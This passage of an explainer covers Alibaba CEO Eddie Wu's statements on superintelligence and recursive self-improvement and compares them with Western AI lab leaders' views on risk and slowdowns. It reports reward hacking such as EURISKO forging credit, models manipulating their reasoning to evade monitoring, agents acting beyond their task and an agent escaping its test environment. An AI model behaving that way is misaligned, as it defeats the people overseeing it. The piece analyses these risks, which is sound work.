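# Eddie Wu's statements on AI risk, safety and the governance of superintelligence

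## Who is Eddie Wu, and what does he say superintelligence will do?

Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming, 吴泳铭) is the chief executive of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company that builds the Qwen family of AI models. In September 2025 he made artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in all areas, the company's stated goal. A year later he said he expects to get there through AI systems that improve themselves. His plans matter well outside China because Alibaba publishes the trained parameters of many Qwen models for anyone to run or modify. *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (施, 祝 and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Zhejiang Daily, puts downloads of these open-weight models at more than 3 billion.

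Wu was the youngest engineer among Alibaba's eighteen founders, according to 新浪网's *阿里AI大集权，为什么是吴泳铭？* (2026), a profile on the Sina portal. He stepped back around 2015 to found the venture capital firm Vision Plus Capital, and became group chief executive in September 2023. A reorganisation in 2026 put him in direct charge of AI. He heads Alibaba Token Hub, a business group that the company created in March 2026, as 叶 (2026) reported for the National Business Daily in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token.) He also chairs the group's technology committee. Tencent and ByteDance each have a senior scientist in that role, and the Sina profile treats Alibaba's arrangement as the exception. Wu rarely gives interviews, so most public evidence of his views comes from a few speeches, especially those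 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou.

Wu's speeches use some terms that people often use loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general cognitive abilities at about the human level. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond that level, and Wu uses the term to mean AI that also improves itself. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which an AI system improves the process that produces its successor, and the successor can then improve the process further. A model that prepares better training data for the next version is part of such a loop only if the next version takes over that job and does it better.

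### The roadmap of September 2025

At Apsara in 2024, Wu argued that the promise of generative AI lay in "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one", not in one or two new smartphone apps, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). He was more specific in his speech of 24 September 2025, for which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) provides an English transcript. He said that AGI appeared inevitable and would free people from 80% of routine work. He described AGI as a beginning and set out three stages leading to ASI, the ultimate goal.

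In the first stage, AI learns from humans. The internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital form, and large models trained on that text learned to converse, follow intentions and reason in several steps. In the second stage, which Wu said the world had already reached, AI assists humans. People set the goals, and the model breaks each one into parts and acts on them using software tools and sometimes physical devices. Wu emphasized coding most in this stage, because an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that can write its own software can, in theory, take on problems of any complexity. He said there may one day be more agents and robots than people.

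Wu called the third stage, in which AI surpasses humans, self-iteration. It needs raw data from the physical world. Wu reasoned that AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people created those fields in text, so a model can learn from the original material. In nearly every other field it learns from summaries that people have already made, and he doubted that a system could surpass humans that way. He gave the example of a car company planning next year's product. The chief executive relies on user surveys and rounds of brainstorming, and an AI that sees only the surveys has only second-hand information. If the AI had all the underlying data from the vehicle, Wu expected it to design a far better car than human teams could through discussion. He compared the change to self-driving, where systems that learn directly from sensor data replaced hand-written rules.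 However, human engineers could use the same vehicle data, so the example shows the value of good measurements at least as much as that of superintelligence.

The other requirement is self-learning. As models grew stronger, Wu expected them to take over the work of the people who build them by building their own training infrastructure, optimising their data pipelines, and upgrading their own architecture (the design of the network). They would also keep learning after release. Each interaction would train the model a little more, each piece of feedback would adjust its parameters, and after countless cycles an early form of ASI would emerge. In this account, the agents of the second stage connect AI to the real-world data that the third stage needs, so wide deployment, which Alibaba Cloud sells, is part of the route to ASI.

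Once AI crosses that "singularity", Wu said, technological progress would speed up beyond what people can imagine. ASI would create "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" to solve problems that humans have not been able to solve. He named medicine, new materials, sustainable energy, climate and interstellar travel, but did not explain how ASI would solve any of them. He asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own, and answered that "we are optimistic about the future". He then described how people would work, without discussing how such a system might go wrong. In his description, a programmer gives one instruction and finds the finished system in the morning, and everyone has the equivalent of 100 graphics processors working for them around the clock.

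In the same speech, Wu said that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms might be able to meet the world's demand for computing, and he promised to go beyond Alibaba's existing three-year, 380-billion-yuan investment plan. His forecast of ASI was therefore part of a case to customers and investors for more data centres, though this does not make it insincere. KrASIA noted that his scheme resembled an earlier Google DeepMind framework that ranks AI by levels and ends at "superhuman".

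Six weeks later, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Wu sounded more patient. In the edited transcript in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025), he went through the same stages but said that surpassing humans "remains far in the future". He also described the second stage as the transition to AGI and said the world was at the very beginning of it. He did not give a date for ASI in either speech.

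### The speech of September 2026

At the Apsara Conference on 22 September 2026, Wu said that machines were becoming the main force in thinking, and that companies would supply thinking at scale as a commodity, as they came to supply mechanical power in the industrial era. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reported that he expects machines eventually to do 99.9% of the world's cognitive work, just as they already do 99.9% of its physical work.

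That percentage is the same claim as Wu's other headline figure, that machines will do more than 1,000 times as much thinking as humans. If machines do 1,000 units of thinking for every unit that people do, their share is 1,000 out of 1,001, or 99.9%. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026), an article for the technology site DoNews, quotes Wu's starting point as 机器思考的总量，大概不到人类的3% ("the total of machine thinking is probably less than 3% of human thinking"). Yicai Global instead quoted him in English as saying that machines account for less than 3% of "total thinking" and that this share could grow at least tens of thousands of times. That wording cannot be right, because a 3% share can only grow about 33-fold before it reaches 100%. Growing from 3% of human thinking to 1,000 times human thinking means multiplying by 1,000 ÷ 0.03, or about 33,000. The multiple would be higher on Wu's assumptions,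 since he said "less than" 3% and also expects human thinking to keep growing.

It is much less clear what he is counting. *阿里的蒸汽机时代*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), observed that Alibaba had published no method for the figure and that nobody can convert it directly into tokens. The commentary took the figure as a strategic assumption about the size of a market, and likened it to horsepower, the unit James Watt used to explain steam engines to customers who knew what a horse could do. That seems the fairest reading. Growth of 33,000-fold is about fifteen doublings. In 2025 Wu had said that token use was doubling every two to three months. If tokens were the right unit and the pace held, that growth would take roughly two and a half to four years. This is only an illustration, and the reports of the speech give no date for the 1,000-fold mark.

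Wu's second prediction was that the defining products of this era do not exist yet. *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026), a report by the Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), describes his analogy with electricity. When Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in 1882, electricity mostly replaced kerosene lamps and candles, and air conditioners and washing machines came later. Wu compared AI coding to the electric light because it does work that people could already do, and he argued that replacing existing work cannot by itself create a new era.

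In his account, one would come from more expert thinking than any society could afford to train people to do. 网易's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), an article on the NetEase portal, gave rare diseases as the example: human experts are few and take many years to train, and research with uncertain returns attracts too few of them. Large numbers of agents could simulate and test one approach after another. One person could also ask for a spacecraft and leave millions of subtasks to machines. This is more of a mechanism than the 2025 list offered, but it is hard to reconcile with Wu's earlier argument. If AI lacks raw data about the physical world, a million agents thinking about a rare disease will still need patients, samples and experiments, and cheaper thinking does not make these cheap.

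According to 澎湃新闻, Wu said the Qwen team intends to train models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) to handle longer and more complex tasks and move towards ASI. The current flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, has more than 2 trillion. 庄 (2026), in the Hangzhou Daily report *AI能生成什么”转向“AI能交付什么*, attributed the plan to an Alibaba researcher and said the expansion would come after Qwen4.5, while 网易 and 李 both counted Qwen4.5 as part of it. Training of Qwen4 has already begun.

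Wu also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Goldman Sachs estimates present capacity at about 5 to 6 gigawatts, 叶 reported, so the plan amounts to roughly a fourfold increase. That is small compared with a 33,000-fold increase in machine thinking. Nearly all of the increase in thinking would have to come from chips and models that do more thinking per watt, from other companies, or from the years after 2032.

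Wu expected people to benefit from AI. "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become," he said in closing, in Yicai Global's translation. He proposed leaving the heavy work to machines and keeping time, creativity and the enjoyment of beauty for humans. According to 李, he also said he wanted AI to align with human culture, taste and values, in a passage on models that handle sound, images and facial expressions.

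### The Qwen3.8-Max run

The largest change from 2025 concerns the third stage. Wu had previously forecast self-iteration, and at Wuzhen he described it as distant. In 2026, according to 李, he named recursive self-improvement as the path to superintelligence, and Alibaba presented a model that had begun to attempt it. Liu Dayiheng (刘大一恒), whom Alibaba had announced as head of Qwen's language-model project on the eve of the conference, gave the most detailed account.

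According to Liu, as reported by 网易, Qwen3.8-Max searched internal testing logs and user feedback for things it did badly. It then set up a process for generating data, built training examples aimed at those weaknesses, designed experiments and diagnosed the errors. The data was tried first on small models, where a failed idea uses little compute, and data that helped there was used to train the Max model. The automated process ran for more than a month and completed 33 effective iterations, about one a day.

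The new version scored 45 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, up from 40. Both 李 and 网易 attributed the gain to RSI combined with other post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its first long pass over general data. Neither said how much of the gain came from each, so it is still unclear how much intelligence the loop adds. The run does show that the loop can keep going and yield usable data.

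李 wrote that humans had "zero participation". That describes only the running of the loop, because users had supplied the feedback and people at Alibaba had decided what the system was for.

Liu described two further experiments that took the model outside its training. In the first, it adapted the software that runs the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash for a new graphics processor from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, and raised throughput by 96%, although it had never encountered the processor before. In the second, it received only the specification for a bus module, the part of a chip that carries data between components. It worked for more than 60 hours, called chip-design tools over 10,000 times and cut the module's area by 42% with no loss of performance. Improving the chips on which later models will train is a second route to self-improvement, which Wu's 2025 roadmap left out.

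The month-long run covers part of the third stage of that roadmap. The model built its own data pipeline and, according to 李, its own training process. Neither 李 nor 网易 described it redesigning its architecture, and its data came from test logs and user feedback, not from the physical world, which Wu had called an essential source. They also did not report whether an improved version of Qwen3.8-Max took over in later rounds. If one did, the loop was fully recursive. If the same version did all the work, Alibaba has automated a large part of model development, but the compounding that Wu expects to lead to superintelligence has not started.

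## What has Wu said about risk and control, and what do critics find missing?

The full English transcript of Wu's 2025 Apsara speech, from Geopolitechs, contains nothing about AI misuse, regulation, alignment or loss of control. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. Wu did mention related topics: how humans will live with ASI, who sets an agent's goals, how a learning system will correct itself, and privacy.

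One commentator asks for outside checks on Alibaba's results, and another wants any self-improving AI to have evaluators it cannot influence. A third notes that China has no public figures known for warning about superintelligence.

### Coexistence, goals and self-correction

Wu came closest to giving a view on the risk from ASI in the 2025 speech when he answered his own question about coexistence. He was optimistic, for reasons drawn from economic history. He said ASI would amplify human intellect as electricity had amplified muscle, so that ten hours of work might yield ten or a hundred times as much as before. He added that earlier productivity revolutions had also created new demands, and that humanity would become stronger than ever.

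That at least partly answers worries about jobs, although machines might meet the new demands too. It doesn't address control, because electricity does not pursue goals or design its own successor, whereas Wu defines ASI partly by its ability to evolve on its own. His description of electricity as a lever also suggests a risk of misuse, since a lever multiplies the strength of anyone who pulls it, including criminals.

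Wu's most definite remark about control is that second-stage agents pursue goals that humans define. He did not repeat this condition for the third stage, in which systems rebuild their own training and architecture, though he may have taken it for granted. But even when a person chooses the goal, the agent works out how to reach it, and the developers' measure of success never quite matches what they want.

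Zhao Zhimin (赵志民), a researcher with a doctorate from Queen's University in Canada, gives an old example of what researchers call reward hacking in *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an explainer on the technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). EURISKO, a 1981 program that could modify itself, kept a list of discoverers and learned to forge contributions in it. Although people had set its goal, it found a way to get credit without doing the work.

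Wu expected that later systems, through continual feedback, would "autonomously optimize, correct biases, and self-iterate". Here "biases" seems to mean errors that show up in use, more than social prejudice, though the English allows either meaning. In both cases, the system needs a standard for telling a bias from a correct answer. If that standard is user feedback and users like flattery, the system will learn to flatter, which will count as an improvement by that standard. Zhao describes a similar failure in Meta-Rewarding, a method in which a model also grades its own grading. The "judge of the judges" gradually came to favour high scores.

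Wu did not address a further difficulty with learning after release. Developers can test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it, but if every interaction then adjusts its parameters, as Wu predicted, the model people use next month will no longer be the one they tested. Developers would have to keep testing it, limit how far it can change, or keep an earlier version to go back to. All of these are possible, and a safety plan for the third stage would presumably include the ones Alibaba intends to use.

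### Privacy and open models

Customers today mostly use AI by sending requests to a model on a remote server. Wu called this arrangement primitive and listed poor privacy among its faults. He proposed instead that models run on all kinds of devices, have persistent memory and be able to update themselves.

Running a model on a phone can keep personal data off a company's servers. However, Wu also wanted devices and the cloud to work together, and a model that remembers more can leak more. His third stage increases the privacy risk further because it requires AI to connect to the full range of raw data from the real world.

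In the same speech, Wu committed Qwen to openness, hoping to make it the "Android" of the AI era. He argued that open models create more value and reach more uses than closed ones. Openness also affects control, because a company can withdraw or repair a model on its own servers but cannot recall parameters that other people have already downloaded. 李 reported that by September 2026 Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models, and developers had made over 300,000 derivatives. Publishing parameters also helps safety, because outside researchers can examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed one. But Wu named no level of capability at which Alibaba would stop publishing parameters, and did not say whether a superintelligent Qwen would be open.

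All of this depends on an English translation. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (Afra Wang, 2025) includes a shorter English transcript of the same speech. It lacks the line about optimism and the remarks on human-defined goals, correcting biases and privacy. A reader who had only that version would conclude that Wu had said nothing on these subjects. Brief qualifications are easy to lose when someone condenses a speech, so gaps in shorter accounts of his other appearances are weak evidence of what he left unsaid.

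### Wuzhen and the 2026 speech

In his Wuzhen speech of November 2025, Wu did name leaving people behind as a social harm that AI companies should prevent. In Zhang's transcript, he said that products people can talk to would open technology to the elderly, children and people with disabilities, and that the industry had to think ahead so that AI would help everyone cross the digital divide. He pointed to a competition that Alibaba's foundation helped run for AI tools in rural education, elderly care, support for autistic children and accessibility.

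He closed with a wish for an "open, collaborative, secure, and inclusive intelligent future". "Secure" is the only word in the transcript that suggests safety, and he did not explain what kind of security he meant. TMTPost edited the text for brevity, so he may have said more.

Huanqiu's *吴泳铭:投入建设AI+云科技平台和大消费平台* (2025) reported some of the remarks Wu had made to financial analysts on a results call that August. He called AI's effect on every industry, and its combination with cloud computing, the largest opportunity in technology for the next ten years. Alibaba had invested more than 100 billion yuan in AI infrastructure and products over four quarters. Readers cannot tell from this news report whether an analyst asked about risk or what Wu answered.

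The evidence for the September 2026 Apsara speech is again press coverage, and two of the reported remarks could be taken for a position on safety. The first, according to Yicai Global, is Wu's closing claim that humans become more powerful as AI does. That is true as long as the AI does what people want, but whether it will is disputed.

Wu's forecast that machines will do 1,000 times as much thinking as people makes human oversight harder to take for granted. By his figure, they do less than 3% as much today. Even if people gave up all other mental work to check the machines, each hour of human thought would have to cover 1,000 hours' worth of machine thought. People could still inspect a sample or review the largest decisions, but they would need machines to check the rest, and some reason to trust those machines.

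His proposal to leave heavy tasks to machines and creativity to humans does not settle the question of control either. It divides work by how burdensome it is, and people could hand over many decisions because they find them burdensome. *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026), a self-published article on the NetEase portal, took the proposal to be about jobs. It noted that a farm labourer before the Industrial Revolution could not have imagined paying to exert himself in a gym. It suggested that people might similarly do the work that interests them one day, and that some present jobs might survive as pastimes. The article did not explain how people would earn a living.

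The second remark is that AI should align with human culture, taste and values. According to 李, Wu's point in that passage was that a sufficiently clever brain was not enough and that AI also had to perceive and interact as people do, although the word "align" makes the remark sound like one about safety. The article then discusses products for this, including a speech-translation model that Alibaba says is faster than human interpreters.

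So Wu was mostly describing AI that communicates naturally and has good taste. This overlaps somewhat with alignment in the safety sense, since a system that misreads a face may also misjudge what its user wants. But a system can understand human values very well and still not act on them, as a skilled fraudster does.

### Who was overseeing Qwen3.8-Max?

李 reported that, in Wu's account of recursive self-improvement, the model also evaluates its own results. That step matters most for control. Zhao argues that when one system both makes and judges the improvements, optimisation exploits the gap between the measure and the real aim.

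Zhao's remedy is to put the evaluator and the limits on permissions outside the evolving system's control. People should keep a final veto, and some tests should be hidden from the system. There is evidence that this helps. AIDE², an automated research system, ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself, which also did better on unfamiliar tasks. Hidden tests reduced its reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

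It is hard to tell how far Alibaba's month-long run met these conditions. In the Zhejiang Daily, 施 and colleagues described RSI simply as AI training itself and said it opened new possibilities for superintelligence. Neither they nor 李 reported who could stop the run, what systems the model could access, or whether anyone reviewed the training data before it went into the larger model.

The claim of "zero participation" is compatible with either close supervision or none, since an engineer can watch a process, ready to switch it off, without taking part in it.

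Artificial Analysis provided one check from outside the loop by scoring the finished model. But a general intelligence score mainly measures ability. A model could gain five points and also become more likely to deceive its users, and the score might not show it. Trying new data on small models has the same limitation, because it can catch a harmful change only if somebody tests for one.

Alibaba does sell controls of roughly the kind that Zhao recommends, and the TMTPost commentary describes two of them. AgentCore manages an agent's identity and permissions, keeps an audit record of its actions, and recovers failed tasks. Agent Sandbox gives the agent an isolated environment. The commentary gives a commercial reason for such tools: companies seldom let AI near contract approvals, customer accounts or financial systems, because these require authorisation and somebody to answer for mistakes.

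Alibaba may have used similar tools on its own run, though the commentary does not mention it. Even then, the tools would address only some of the risks. A permission system can stop a customer's agent from deleting a database, but a self-improving system produces another model, and an audit of file access will not reveal whether the training data made that model behave badly.

Filters for harmful content have a similar limit. They can block instructions for making a weapon, but they do not test what a successor will do when nobody is watching. A company could therefore protect its chatbot and its customers' agents very well and still have no plan for the third stage.

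### The criticism and the reply

In an essay published on the day of the 2025 speech, Wang called Wu China's first ASI evangelist and wrote that the speech echoed Silicon Valley's "apocalyptic optimism". Wang also argued that China lacks an equivalent of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who argues that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, or of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds alignment research.

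Wang's observation was about Chinese technology culture and did not fault Alibaba for lacking a safety plan. Wang was rather won over by the speech and praised the car example as concrete. The observation still bears on Wu's optimism, because an executive who seldom meets a prominent opponent has less need to prepare an answer.

The TMTPost commentary raised a different objection a year later, that the results of the Qwen3.8-Max experiments came from Alibaba and still needed more outside verification. This objection concerned the performance figures, but it applies more strongly to safety. Customers will find out through use if a model is worse than advertised, but they have no comparable way to discover that nobody supervised its training.

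Zhao finds no public evidence, from any laboratory, that an improved system is better at making the next improvement. Without that ability there is no runaway acceleration, and a plan for controlling superintelligence becomes less urgent. But Zhao considers how the self-improvement loop closes more important than whether it does, because a system whose standards have drifted will go on optimising a distorted goal. This can do damage even without runaway acceleration, and it is the more immediate problem for Alibaba, which has already run such a loop for a month.

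Together, these points make a stronger criticism than any of the three commentators made alone. Alibaba announced a goal that Wu said would change the world beyond imagination, and a year later presented a first attempt at the method. Neither the 2025 transcript nor the reports of the 2026 speech by 李 and Yicai Global give any condition under which the company would slow down or stop.

Wu's silence about safety procedures in his keynote seems to be weak evidence that Alibaba lacks them. The company could have dangerous-capability tests, limits on access and people with the authority to halt a training run, and Wu would have had little reason to describe them to customers who had come to hear about cloud services. The company's policies, the test results it publishes with its models and the commitments it has signed are better evidence.

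The reply works less well for Wu's own views. In 2025 he had time to discuss interstellar travel, and he raised the question of coexistence with the audience himself, so a sentence on what might go wrong would have fit.

A better defence is that in 2025 Wu still thought ASI was far off, and someone who believes that can reasonably leave the question of control for later. By September 2026, Alibaba had begun trying recursive self-improvement, which weakened that defence.

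## How do his statements compare with those of Western lab leaders?

Ten days before Wu named recursive self-improvement as the path to superintelligence, the heads of two leading American laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for AI development to slow down (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The Associated Press mentioned such calls when it covered Wu's speech on 22 September (ABC News, 2026, *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans*).

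Yicai Global and 李 mention no reply to the Americans in their accounts of the speech. Wu could easily have known of the debate, since in July the site TMTPost carried an interview by the podcast 硅谷101 (2026), *最快半年AI跑通自进化？*, that opened with Anthropic's call for a way to slow or pause AI. The speech could not have been a response to the more detailed American proposals, which came later, at the end of November and in early December.

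### Self-improving AI

Wu uses the term recursive self-improvement for something Alibaba has already begun. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserved it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. They wrote that no one had built such a system and that it was not inevitable, but that it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A month earlier Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

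Anthropic's evidence suggests that in mid-2026 the loop still needed people to choose problems and decide how to score the results. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. One safety experiment tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

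Claude was less reliable at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour. A second Claude, with access to how each session ended, judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better step. It preferred the best model's step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

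Anthropic and Wu differ most over what happens to errors across repeated cycles of development. Wu expected a continually learning system to correct its biases over successive cycles. Favaro and Clark described a future in which today's models misbehave only rarely, but the misbehaviour compounds as they build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control. They also allowed for a good outcome, in which well-aligned models discover safety methods that people have missed. The outcome depends largely on whether checks remove faults faster than training adds them, and Favaro and Clark conceded that developers might be unable to build the tools to find out.

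OpenAI's chief scientist was more confident that recursive self-improvement is coming. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He added that OpenAI steers its research towards this because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Wu could have made both statements. But Pachocki stressed that he was not recommending that AI research be greatly accelerated, and he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

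OpenAI also stressed that people were still involved. In a companion post, which Fortune (2026) described, it said that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. 李, by contrast, presented the absence of people from Alibaba's loop as part of the achievement.

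### Catastrophe and loss of control

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. The statement is a poor test of Wu's views because he became Alibaba's chief executive only that September.

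The American warnings have become more specific since then. In January 2026 Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on AI's imminent risks, which Kahn (2026) covered for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The essay's main image is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz summarised as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, coordinating at machine speed. Wu's forecast that machines will do 1,000 times as much thinking as humans is similar to this. Amodei concluded that power was growing faster than institutions could, whereas Wu saw a commodity for companies to supply. Berkowitz reported that by September Amodei was warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet within as little as six months.

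Pachocki's essay is more useful for judging Wu's statements because it distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means an AI tries to do what someone has asked. Value alignment means it holds general principles and acts on them sensibly in unfamiliar situations, including when it believes nobody is watching. Wu's remark that humans define the goals of second-stage agents concerns only goal alignment. Pachocki gave an example of how the two can diverge. In an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

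Pachocki was also frank about monitoring. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company does not train the model on how that reasoning looks, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. He wrote that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any. Alibaba's engineers might have the same problem if they tried to monitor Qwen3.8-Max through a month of unattended work.

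Some employees went further than their executives. Parekh (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills every human within a decade at more than one in ten. Hubinger also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

There is less evidence of Hassabis's views. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial ridiculing Amodei, listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose people had joined the September call for a slowdown. We cannot tell from one line by an opponent what Hassabis himself said or how far he agreed.

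### Limits and slowdowns

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quoted their view that it would be better never to build superintelligence than to surrender human control. She also noted that they had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

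They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

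Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. He noted that loss measures the pretrained model and does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

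Qwen3.8-Max's reported gain in Alibaba's run came from self-improvement and other post-training, so a measure of the raw pretrained model would not detect it. A company could therefore obey a perplexity limit and still run the kind of loop that worries Kaplan.

Amodei has proposed controlling the loop itself. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

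In September Anthropic had proposed three public measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic gave its own figures and said it would bring in outside evaluators with access to internal systems. The same information about the Qwen3.8-Max run would answer many of the questions the press accounts leave open.

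These proposals concern Alibaba whether or not Wu comments on them. Favaro and Clark wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and any lab that secretly continued could take the lead. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis called this an extremely complex form of arms control. It would be harder still without China's largest developers, and Wu is directly in charge of AI at one of them.

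### Is the contrast fair?

Like Wu, Western lab leaders promise great benefits from AI. Pachocki wrote of new therapies and "broad material abundance". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that he had entered the field hoping to speed up medical research. Of the Western leaders here, Altman sounds most like Wu. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman listed scientific discovery, new businesses and treatments for disease, and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They then argued for limits, whereas Wu's 2025 speech went from its list of benefits to a question about coexistence, and then to optimism.

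Favaro and Clark were also more cautious than Wu about how soon the benefits would arrive. They pointed out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. They expected such bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people, even if AI research ran at the speed of computers.

A harder objection is that the lab leaders who warn about AI are still building it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared Altman's worry to a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier likened Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he said that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposed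 that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

Other critics think the warnings are good for business. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not believe Anthropic's June report was a genuine call to slow down. A Miami Herald writer said the company's safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar", since Anthropic had scaled up its most powerful model a day after filing to go public. Parekh, citing Reuters, noted that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the waiting period. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai said Anthropic's proposed pause came with strict limitations.

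In the labs' defense, Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so careful developers can reduce it by taking part. Pachocki said the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous systems, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Favaro and Clark argued that one developer stopping alone would mostly change who was in front. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

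That condition is convenient, because nobody can yet meet it. But the companies have made some sacrifices without waiting for it to be met. OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". That pause and a six-week delay are modest, but they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

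Wu's optimism helps sell cloud computing, just as Anthropic's caution may help sell Claude, but either view could still be right. The more important difference is that the American lab leaders have said things that others can hold them to. Häggström could attack the 14-day wait because Amodei gave a specific number. Wu has given numbers for parameters and gigawatts, but the accounts of his speeches contain none for safety.

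Wu also had reasons not to echo the American lab leaders. According to the Associated Press, those leaders, including Amodei, were warning that China's AI development threatened the United States while calling for a general slowdown. Wu spoke the day before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks that were expected to cover AI. Alibaba was planning much larger models that would bring it closer to the best American ones, and an immediate slowdown could have left it behind. It would have been awkward for a Chinese executive to endorse the Americans' call. He could still have explained how Alibaba keeps control of its own models, since that would not have required him to agree with Amodei about China.

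## How do China's AI rules and politics bear on what Wu says?

Eight days before Wu's 2026 Apsara speech, TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, urged vigilance about recursive self-improvement in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee wrote that AI was already showing signs of it, and asked whether the technology would advance beyond people's ability to foresee and control it. The framework is only guidance. China's binding rules mostly concern services that companies offer to the public, and few of them cover how a company trains its next model.

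### What the law requires of Alibaba

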